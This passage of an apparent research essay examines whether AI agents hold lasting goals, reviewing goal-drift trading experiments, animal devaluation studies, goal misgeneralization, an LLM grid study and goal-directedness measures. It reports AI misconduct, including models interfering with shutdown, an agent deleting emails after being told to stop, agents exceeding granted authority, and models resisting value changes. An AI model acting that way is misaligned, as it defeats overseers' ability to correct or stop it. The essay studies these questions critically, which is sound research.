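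In a separate comment, Soares argued that a full plan, worked out in advance and then followed blindly, would be far too big. A biologist planning a series of experiments this way would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, along with an interpretation of each result and any new theories it might suggest. Running each experiment and thinking only about the result that comes in takes much less work. The crate table has the same problem, and Soares's argument seems right about any task with many surprises.

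Soares also claims, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the programmers trained for. Like Ngo and colleagues, Soares compares this to human evolution, adding that the invention of birth control showed that people had never been aiming at descendants as such. Similarly, an AI that did well in training might have been aiming at a mix of things correlated with success. Soares warns that if the AI is good at overcoming obstacles, an attempt to shut it down is another obstacle for it to overcome.

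The first claim is close to true by definition, and Soares calls it almost tautological. The warning about shutdown isn't, because it requires the system to keep its target after people no longer want it pursued, and success at long tasks doesn't establish that it would.

### Asking for X and then for Y

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this objection in reply to the essay. Suppose a system is very good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?", and someone carries out its answers. This will produce a lot of X, despite obstacles. Christiano asked what happens when someone requests Y from the same system. If it helps bring about Y just as well, it seems to have a general skill at working out what leads to what, and no attachment to X.

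Christiano pointed out that agents built from language models already adapt to obstacles when someone asks them to achieve something. But people can redirect them with a different prompt, and the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. Christiano said that anyone who argues from "it wants X while working on X" to "it will resist a change of task" is using "want" in two different senses.

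A commenter defending Soares answered that a system which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still want things. On this view, people should first accept that doing long tasks goes with wanting things, and then argue about whether the wants will be visible and under control. The commenter also conceded that a lot of reinforcement learning could make the wants harder to control.

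Another commenter questioned whether an AI needs long-term wants to complete a long task. Suppose a company trains an AI for six-month projects by having a person rate each hour of its work by how well it seems to serve the project. The AI might aim only to do an hour's work that the rater will approve of. The project would still get finished, much as a company can pursue a ten-year plan through employees who each think about the current week. But hourly ratings might miss too much, in which case systems trained on final results would do better, and Soares's argument is strongest for those systems.

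A later review of the essay added that a system could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity. If the desire for integrity is strong enough, it prevails when the two conflict, so a system can pursue a target persistently and still give it up for a reason.

Some of this dispute is about what "want" means. Soares's definition requires a system to reach the same outcome from many starting points, but people can disagree about whether a new instruction counts as a new starting point. If it does, a system that switches from X to Y when asked doesn't want X. If it doesn't, the system wants X for as long as X is its task. Even if we stop using the word, as Chalmers recommends, we can still ask whether the system's behaviour keeps aiming at X after its assignment changes or ends.

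Suppose a policy has followed instructions to go through the door in a hundred runs, and is now told to stay in the room. The obstacle test is useful again, because it can distinguish a lasting goal from a habit.

| What drives the policy | Told to stay | Told to stay, with a crate on the old path |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at whatever task it has | Stays | Stays |
| Reaching the goal as a final goal | Goes through the door | Goes round the crate and through the door |
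| A habit of repeating the old moves | Goes through the door | Stops at the crate |

The table's predictions hold only if the policy understands the new instruction and has no reason to hide its goal. A system that expected people to correct any disobedience might stay in the room for now so that it could pursue its goal later. The test also would not detect a final goal that every assignment serves. Christiano thought a system that earns high reward in many different settings would be especially likely to want reward itself, or something that always comes with it. Such a system would switch from X to Y as soon as it was told to.

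### Whether targets outlast their assignments

Current systems have plenty of the ability that Soares's argument starts from. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring it by how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes on 50% of attempts. That was about an hour in early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Anyone who accepts Soares's definition should therefore say that these models want things while they work. But success at evaluators' tasks can't show what would happen to the target once the task was over.

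Research on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions, comes closer. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four language models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one test, they gave an agent the lasting goal of cutting the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but told it to maximise profit first, as a temporary means to that end. The agent was supposed to notice when the fund reached a certain size, then buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. Failing to switch would be an early sign of what the researchers call intrinsification, in which an instrumental goal becomes permanent.

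Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not buy the wrong stocks in any of 240 runs, with profit phases of up to 64 rounds. The agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones, so some of their apparent attachment to profit was a failure to sell the old stocks.

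Arike and colleagues thought it more likely that the agents drifted because they continued the pattern of their earlier behaviour than because they had come to value profit for its own sake. To test this, they replaced the agents' replies from the profit phase with strings of random characters. If agents drifted because pursuing profit had led them to value it, they should not have drifted here, since they had no record of pursuing it. Yet they drifted more often as the number of random replies grew. When the researchers instead filled the same length of text with one repeated token, drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. Most of the correlations behind the pattern-matching explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

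Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the tests with newer models and added one that is nearly the experiment needed to answer Christiano's question. Each agent spent 15 rounds maximising profit. The experimenters then rewrote its original instructions to make minimising emissions the goal, and watched it for ten more rounds. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched. Almost every agent followed one goal or the other completely.

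Two models appeared to keep pursuing the profit target after it was no longer assigned. But the experimenters changed the instructions without announcing it, and the record still contained 15 rounds of profit-seeking. Menon and colleagues say that the agents may not have noticed the change, or may have chosen to follow their earlier behaviour. In another of their tests, the instructions named profit as the goal and a user's message then asked for lower emissions. The standard version of Claude mostly did what the user asked, which makes a final goal of profit look unlikely, because an agent that cared about profit for its own sake would not drop it so easily. This argument doesn't rule out such a goal for Qwen, which held to the profit goal more often in that test.

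Agents can also pick up a target from another agent. The newer models kept to their assigned goal through 30 rounds of contrary news and emails from stakeholders. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. After one long handover, most models worked out the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept stocks that the previous agent had bought for the old goal. In a simpler simulation, where the agents had to put emergency-room patients in order, most recovered fully. The inherited drift looks more like being misled by a record than pursuing a goal, since an agent's own goal should not depend so much on who traded before it.

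Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not carry over to newer ones. Reports from ordinary use are more recent but harder to interpret. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it started deleting emails and carried on after Yue told it to stop. The rule about approval had apparently dropped out when the software condensed a very large inbox to fit the model's working memory, so the agent may just have been doing the task as it then stood, rather than acting as Soares's obstacle-remover. It is more worrying that the agent carried on after being told to stop, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether it was working round the order or failing to act on it.

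SmarterArticles also describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of test runs. An agent can exceed its authority while still working on the task its user set, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents keep pursuing a target after a task ends.

In all the trading experiments, the goals arrive in a prompt. The network does not change between phases, so whatever makes the agents keep pursuing profit after the change must be in the record of the run. Goals can also come from training. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although no prompt had told them to. This is closer to the lasting target that Soares has in mind, because the models were protecting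 something that their current instructions had not supplied. Starting the second phase with an empty record would probably stop the trading agents from pursuing profit, but it would not remove a value learned in training.

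## What a policy does when the resource stops being useful

An experimenter can make an outcome harder to reach by adding an obstacle, or can leave the route clear and remove the reason for taking it. Opening the door in the room with the key does the second, because the key is no longer needed. Psychologists have run tests of the second kind on rats since the early 1980s to find out whether an animal presses a lever to get food or only out of habit.

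### Spoiled food and free food

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then made some rats averse to the pellets they had worked for, and the others averse to the free ones, by pairing those pellets with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats returned to the lever, the first group pressed less than the second. In this technique, called outcome devaluation, researchers make an outcome worthless to a subject and then test whether the subject still acts to get it.

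During the test, pressing the lever produces nothing. If pellets still arrived, a rat could learn from them that pressing leads to something nasty, and even a habit would fade. Without them, the rat has to combine two facts it learned at different times, that the lever gives these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. The comparison with a second food controls for the possibility that feeling ill just makes rats less active. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers that give different flavours, so that experimenters can compare how much an animal presses each one.

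The amount of training affects whether animals keep working for food they no longer want. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals that had learned the task, but had practised little beyond that, pressed less once they had experienced the spoiled food. Akam and colleagues explain that after much longer training, animals may keep pressing anyway. The method also works without illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, experimenters gave mice 45 minutes of free access to the flavoured drink they had been working for, and mice with limited training then pressed less for it than after filling up on another flavour. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains the difference in terms of memory: an animal performs a goal-directed action with the goal in mind and a habit without it, and repetition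 can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. A policy that has taken the key in thousands of locked rooms has had plenty of repetition, but repetition may not affect a network as it affects a rat.

Contingency degradation changes the link between an action and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and the experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not the animal presses. The animal presses less, which suggests that it had been keeping track of what pressing achieved.

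In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed using both tests to decide whether an animal's action is intentional. The action must depend on a belief about its result, which contingency tests can check, and on a desire for that result, which devaluation can check. Lever pressing can pass both tests, but running towards food may not, even though it looks more purposeful. In one experiment, a food bowl moved away from chicks twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them when they backed away, but the chicks kept chasing it. A policy that heads for any key in view could be doing something similar.

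The unlocked room is closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation. Fetching the key used to get the door open, but now the door is open whatever the policy does. To devalue the outcome, an experimenter would keep the door locked and make the goal behind it worthless. An agent that wants the key only as a means should not fetch it in either room, as long as it knows what has changed.

### Three reasons to keep fetching the key

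When a rat keeps pressing a lever for spoiled pellets, psychologists usually call it a habit, and few would suggest that the rat has come to value pressing. The idea that a policy has come to value a resource for its own sake is harder to dismiss. A policy that fetches the key when the door is already open may have a habit of responding to keys, whatever the result. It may have keys as a final goal. Or its only goal may be what is behind the door, and it has not detected that the door is open.

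Together, two further tests can distinguish these three explanations, at least in their simple forms. One puts a crate on the policy's usual path to the key. The other removes the key for one run, so the policy has to try the door without it, and then puts the key back.

| Explanation for fetching the key | With a crate on the usual path | After going through the open door without a key |
|---|---|---|
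| Habit | Stops at the crate | Still fetches the key |
| Keys as a final goal | Goes round the crate to the key | Still fetches the key |
| Open door not noticed | Goes round the crate to the key | Leaves the key |

The test without the key works only if the policy can remember the earlier run. For a policy with no memory, the experimenter can make the change more obvious, for example by removing the door. The experimenter can also add spare keys, since mistaking the door for a locked one would explain collecting one key but not three. If a habit is flexible enough to get round crates, the experimenter can make the detour longer. An agent with a fixed bonus for keys should stop going for them once the detour reaches a predictable length.

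### Habits that pass for planning

Some habits respond to recent events, which makes them much harder to distinguish from planning. Neuroscientists encountered this problem with the two-step task, which they hoped would serve the same purpose as a devaluation test while producing far more data.

In the simplified version that Akam and colleagues analysed, the subject chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to room a 80 per cent of the time and to room b otherwise, while action B does the reverse. One room gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these reward rates swap every 50 trials.

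Suppose the subject chooses A, reaches room b by the rare route, and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which only tracks how much reward has followed each action, becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner, which predicts where each action leads, tends to switch to B, because B usually leads to room b. Researchers therefore look at how often a subject repeats a choice that led to a reward through a rare transition.

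Akam and colleagues simulated agents that never look ahead and still show the planner's pattern. One of them learns four fixed responses:

- after a reward in room a, choose A;
- after a reward in room b, choose B;
- after no reward in room a, choose B;
- after no reward in room b, choose A.

These responses work because where a reward turned up is a clue to which room is currently better. An agent that always follows them chooses the better action 80 per cent of the time, except just after a swap. A more sophisticated agent keeps a running estimate of which room is better and has one fixed response for each possibility. With the best settings, it earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar to the planner's.

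The agent with four responses is easy to identify because only the latest trial affects its choice. The agent with the running estimate is harder to identify. Akam and colleagues could do it by checking which model best fitted its choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas people doing the original task typically complete about 200 trials. The researchers suggest changing the task so that A and B sometimes swap destinations. A planner can adjust to that, but a stock response such as "room a is better, so choose A" stops working. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task with such swaps.

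A neural network can also pass the standard test after its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have been frozen. Wang and colleagues (2018) used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, on 10,000 episodes of the two-step task. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 more episodes, in which it showed the planner's pattern.

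The network could do this because its inputs included its last action and reward, so its activity could carry information from trial to trial. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reported an earlier version of the experiment, in which performance fell to chance without the reward input. Wang and colleagues call the effect meta-reinforcement learning, because slow training of the weights produces a network that can learn faster through its activity. The network also predicted future reward, and its prediction errors closely matched those of a planning algorithm.

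The network may not have planned. *Learning to reinforcement learn* acknowledges that the behaviour has other interpretations and cites Akam and colleagues. In the 2018 experiment, the actions never swapped destinations, so a network with a running estimate and fixed responses could have done just as well. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) makes this explanation more plausible by reporting experiments that support the idea that the activity of such networks acts as a belief state, an estimate of facts the network can't observe directly.

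A key policy with frozen weights might likewise stop fetching keys after it meets one open door. If its training included long stretches of locked rooms and of unlocked ones, it could have learned to skip the key whenever doors seem to be open, without working out what keys are for. Whether the policy plans or follows a habit like this matters little if we only want to know whether it values keys for their own sake, because either way it would leave the useless key. The difference matters more for predicting what the policy will do after a change that training never included. For example, an experimenter could build a room where picking up the key locks an open door. A planner that knows this would avoid the key, while a habit learned in ordinary rooms would be unaffected by the change.

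### Keys and chests

The experiment with keys and boxes that Ngo and colleagues describe was an early test of this kind on a trained network. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) adapted it from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. The agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and gave a reward, while picking up a key gave no reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes reversed that ratio, so half the keys were useless.

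In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay lowered its discounted return. It also occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which were displayed in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that training may have favoured this objective because there is more often a key to collect than a chest to open.

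The spare keys make it less likely that the agent had failed to notice a change, though it may have acted as if chests were still plentiful. The keys in the corner of the screen are evidence against a final goal of having keys, because the agent already had them. A strong attraction to anything that looks like a key would explain both kinds of mistake. Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives might also explain their agents' behaviour. They applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices to paths through a small grid, not to the key mazes.

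*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares an agent that values only chests with one that also values keys, and identifies the mazes where behaviour can distinguish the two goals. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the agents behave almost alike, because both need the keys and go on to open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys usually makes long detours to collect them all, so it opens chests later. Unreachable keys make no difference under either goal.

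Attachment to a resource can also vary in degree. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collect apples while monsters chase them, and shields protect them from the monsters but are useless once the monsters are gone. Agents trained only on short runs, when monsters were usually still present, collected somewhat fewer shields and more apples after the monsters were gone than before. But they still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on longer runs.

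Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the far right of a level. When they moved the coin, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. They report no such test with keys, but the result suggests that even a few unlocked rooms in training might stop many policies from making the detour.

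### A language model and a useless key

The agents in the mazes learned about keys from a single game, whereas a language model is trained on many stories, manuals and games that mention keys before anyone gives it a task. Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025 with downloadable weights. At each step, the prompt contained a grid made of text symbols, an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and an explanation that the model needed a key to open a locked door. The model then chose to move up, down, left or right.

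The researchers ran the model 100 times in a grid with a locked door and 100 times in one without the door, where the key was useless. They also did 100 pairs of runs in a grid with two equally short routes to the goal. In each pair, one run had a useless key on one of the routes and the other had no key.

| Grid | Runs in which the model took the key | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
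| No door, key useless | 17.0% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two routes, no key | – | 75.5% |

In the grid without a door, about 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal. Of the non-optimal moves, 75 per cent took it towards the key, which is only about 2 per cent of all its moves. Some wrong moves would bring the model closer to the key by accident. Arghal and colleagues don't report how many would have gone the same way with no key there, so it is hard to tell from the 75 per cent alone how strongly the key attracted the model.

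The two-route grid has a control without a key, but the published results don't give the share of control runs that took the route where the key would have been. If the model had no preference between the routes, 67.3 per cent is well above the half we would expect. If it already preferred that route, the key may have had less influence. The difference in success, 71.4 against 75.5 per cent, could easily be chance.

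Another set of controls tested whether the model's performance depended on a grid's layout. The researchers reflected, rotated or transposed grids, or swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant difference in success or accuracy across 300 pairs. This is good evidence that the layout didn't affect how well the model navigated. The model could still have preferred one of two equally short routes, since both count as optimal and the accuracy score would be the same either way.

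Arghal and colleagues suspect a conflict between the goal in the prompt and associations from the model's training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. In the terms used for the key policy, such an association is closest to a habit. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the key a meaningless name and symbol without changing the rules. If the model's attraction to the key comes from the word's associations, it should mostly disappear.

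The prompt may also explain the detours. Under the heading "Important", it included the advice that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door, and the grids without a door used the same prompt. The model may sometimes have followed this advice without checking whether there was a door. If so, deleting the advice or adding that the grid has no doors should stop the detours, even if the key is still called a key.

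The model could also have valued keys weakly as a final goal, which would explain why it took the key much more often when it lay on a shortest route. But a competent agent with even a slight preference for keys would almost always take one that required no detour, and this model did so in only two-thirds of runs. Its failures may have been navigation errors, since only 76 per cent of its moves on the two-route grid were optimal. Placing keys at a range of distances from the route would help to test the weak-goal explanation.

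Unlike the trading agents, the model can't have been continuing its earlier behaviour, because the prompt contained no history of its moves. Something in the prompt or in its trained weights must have led it to the key.

The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to identify what was in each square of the grid from the model's internal activity. The better kind of probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but it identified walls less accurately. So the model seems to have a rough internal map of the grid.

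This map may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map that the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but more than one of the four moves is often optimal, so some wrong moves would be right by chance even on an unrelated map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the recovered map.

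Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing. After reasoning, the next few moves were easier to read from the model, but longer sequences and the map were harder. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the whole grid to the immediate choice.

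A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. Replacing it at one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing it at every layer at once always did. The move stayed the same in all 144 control cases where it should have. The information that guides the model's moves therefore seems to be spread across many layers, and the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on the particular activity that the probes read.

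The probes covered only grids with a goal, open squares and walls, and had no category for keys or doors, so they provide no evidence about how the model represents the key. A probe trained on the grids with keys might show whether the model represents a locked door when there isn't one. If it does, that would support the explanation that the model hadn't noticed the door was missing. The behavioural results show that a useless key can influence this model, but not why. They also come from one small model on its "low" reasoning setting, so larger models may behave differently.

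### Changing the instructions

A rat has to taste spoiled food to learn that it is spoiled, but an experimenter can tell a language model in one sentence that the key is now useless or that a different outcome matters more. The sentence must both change what the model should do and make sure the model notices the change. If the model keeps pursuing the key, it may have misunderstood the sentence or given more weight to another instruction, so this behaviour isn't enough to show that getting the key is a final goal.

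In 2025, the research group Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with being switched off while working through a series of tasks. The resource here is staying on, because a model that is off can't finish its tasks. Whether the result showed a drive for self-preservation was disputed. The models had instructions both to complete the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and the prompt left some doubt about which came first, so they may have interfered only to finish the tasks.

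Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same set-up and found that the models they tested stopped interfering when the instructions clearly put allowing the shutdown ahead of finishing the tasks. We would expect this if the models had treated staying on as a means to finishing their work. A model with a strong final goal of staying on would have as much reason to interfere as before, unless it suspected a test and was hiding the goal. In Palisade's later tests, the wording of the instructions also made a large difference, but some models still interfered when explicitly told not to.

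The clearer instructions therefore explain much of the original result, but not every case. A model might also have a weak preference for staying on, which a clear order can outweigh. An experimenter could test for this by giving a model two equally good ways to finish its work, only one of which keeps it running afterwards. Arghal and colleagues used a similar design when they put a key on one of two equally short routes.

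Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how far a short addition to the end of a prompt can shift this kind of behaviour. The tests used 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring and gaining extra access. One addition told the model to put completing its objective first and to preserve its ability to act. Another told it to be transparent and to accept being overridden. A second language model then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a strategy predicted by Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

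For the 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with ordinary instruction training, the rate was 81.7 per cent with the first ending and 2.8 per cent with the second. For the version trained for longer reasoning, it fell from 73.2 to 4.2 per cent. For the base model, which had no instruction training, it fell only from 60.0 to 25.4 per cent. The smaller drop may simply be because base models are worse at following instructions, so the 25.4 per cent isn't good evidence that the model resists instructions.

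These results fit the skill description well. The same network gives answers that support or reject gaining control depending on what it is told, just as Christiano's system worked towards X or Y on request. In Qwen3's larger instruction-trained versions, the second ending raised the rate of outright refusals to about 20 per cent, which accounts for part of the drop. The scenarios measured what models wrote, and a model that endorses a strategy in an answer might not carry it out.

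Hoscilowicz reports no results for prompts without either ending. The large gap shows that instructions can greatly change the models' behaviour, but not how the models behave without them. If a model often endorsed seeking control under a neutral prompt, it might have a tendency that clear instructions usually override. If it rarely did, the 81.7 per cent would mostly reflect the model following the instruction in the first ending.

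## Measures of goal-directedness and the problem of separating it from ability

A policy that fetches the key in a locked room must have enough ability to get the key and enough motivation to go for it. A policy that doesn't fetch the key may lack either. It may be unable to find a way round the furniture, or it may have no motivation to get keys, and the failure doesn't show which.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability being tested. For this reason, Arghal and colleagues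 tested their model's abilities before studying its goals.

Any measure of goal-directedness has to account for ability. One approach is to allow for every level of ability, and another is to measure ability separately and divide it out.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction. MEG scores a policy against a utility function, here a reward function that represents a goal. The policy is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues this goal lets us predict its behaviour better than chance.

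In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

To score the mouse, an observer needs to know what to expect from a mouse that wants cheese. A perfect one would get it every time, but this one may be clumsy, so the observer considers every level of success. For each level, the observer takes the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. These policies form a family π_β. When β = 0, the choice is random. As β grows, the policy takes the better action more and more reliably. The score is then:

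MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k))]

Here k is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all the policy's decisions, and E is the average over what the policy actually does.

The best predictor of this mouse is a policy that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. It gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Tossing a coin would give −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, with a log probability of 0, and scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each move by the clumsy mouse typically multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-directed policy by about 1.2, and each move by the reliable mouse doubles them.

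MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utilities by a nonzero constant or adding a constant to them leaves the score unchanged. A policy scores 0 if it acts at random or can't affect the goal. The highest possible score is the sum of log k over all decisions, where k is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches this score if every decision has a single best action and the policy always takes it. Longer tasks with more options therefore allow higher scores, so a score of 5 can mean quite different things in different tasks.

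Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a policy's results are an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. This change seems essential for a policy in a room with keys, since without it a policy that avoids keys looks as key-directed as one that hoards them.

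Their experiments used a grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent had to reach a goal in one corner without stepping onto a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The score for the assigned goal was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. In general, more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well on it is weaker evidence of a goal.

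MEG can also search for the utility function that best fits the behaviour, within a class the observer chooses. In that version, scores stayed between 32 and 36 however wide the goal was. The best policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked strongly directed towards a narrower goal than the assigned one.

A high MEG score is limited evidence that a policy has a goal, because MEG compares goal-based explanations of behaviour only with chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared them with mechanical rules. A policy that grabs every key by reflex is very predictable, so MEG gives it the maximum score for pursuing keys.

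### Missing cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Several of its objections are variations on the mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is as good as any other, so a mouse searching for cheese looks no different from one wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the definition therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But the original definition gives the mouse a score of 0, because it can't affect whether it gets cheese. They concede this in a footnote, and reply that 0 is the highest score possible in that grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. This is true, but the problem is with the choice of grid. Scheffler's cat at the empty mouse hole is an earlier example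 of the same problem, and the solution is again to test the animal where there is something to find.

The definition also gives 0 to a stone that supposedly craves cheese, because a stone can't do anything to get it. Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say the result depends on how the observer models the situation, which is partly right. If all ways of falling in have the same utility, every choice is equally good and the score is 0. But if the observer records which side the mouse fell in from and searches for a utility function over that record, a mouse that always turns left will score highly for falling in from the left.

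MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the choice of variables among their measure's limitations. At the extreme, every policy that never acts randomly is perfectly directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it produces would be pointless. If the observer leaves out the variable that the policy is directed towards, the score may be misleadingly low.

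The objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, and it may or may not still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish an agent with one goal from an agent with the same goal plus one more condition, such as an agent that wants to win a tennis match from one that wants to win it by a certain margin. MEG can help where the two goals favour different behaviour, as it did when it picked out the nearest goal squares. An experimenter could likewise test the key policy by offering it both brass and steel keys. But one can always add another condition, and MEG can compare only the goals that someone has thought of.

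The next example has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice then depends on the other's, so the causal diagram that MEG relies on contains a loop. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

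This objection holds when the agents adapt to each other. It is weaker if the second mouse follows a fixed policy, because the observer can then treat that mouse as part of the environment, like a moving wall. The original definition covers that case, but not a market of traders who respond to one another.

Rajcic and Søgaard have similar doubts about looking for goals inside a system. Researchers often do this with probes, the small classifiers that Arghal and colleagues used to read a model's map of its grid. Two systems might pursue cheese through different internal mechanisms, so a probe that works on one might fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow doesn't need to represent cheese.

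To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the networks don't encode their goals directly. The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, and anyone could identify its task by running it on a few examples, so the weights must contain the information these probes failed to extract. The experiment also didn't test probes that read a network's activity while it works, as most probes do, including those in the grid study.

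Rajcic and Søgaard would rather see researchers observe agents in realistic simulations than try to detect their goals. But they don't object to goal-directedness scores as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them. MacDermott and colleagues take a similar position, describing their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

### Dividing performance by ability

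Everitt and colleagues criticise MEG and similar measures for a different reason, which is that they ignore differences in ability. The mouse that scores 0.19 may want cheese as much as the mouse that scores 0.69, and just have a worse nose. They instead define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. The formula is:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

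R is the system's average return on the task, R₀ is the average return from random actions, and R_c is the highest average return that a policy with the same relevant abilities could earn. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means its abilities were underestimated.

Suppose a policy finds the key in 80 per cent of tests where that is the only task, and gets through the door in 90 per cent of tests where it starts with the key. If it used both abilities fully, it would reach the goal in 72 per cent of locked rooms. If it reaches the goal in only 54 per cent, and random moves never succeed, its score is 0.54/0.72 = 0.75. A less able policy that reaches the goal in 40 per cent of rooms could still score 1, if that is the most its abilities allow.

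The researchers tested language models on stacking three, four or five simulated blocks. A model could measure a block's height as often as it liked, but each reading was noisy, with a typical error of 10 per cent. There were four main tasks:

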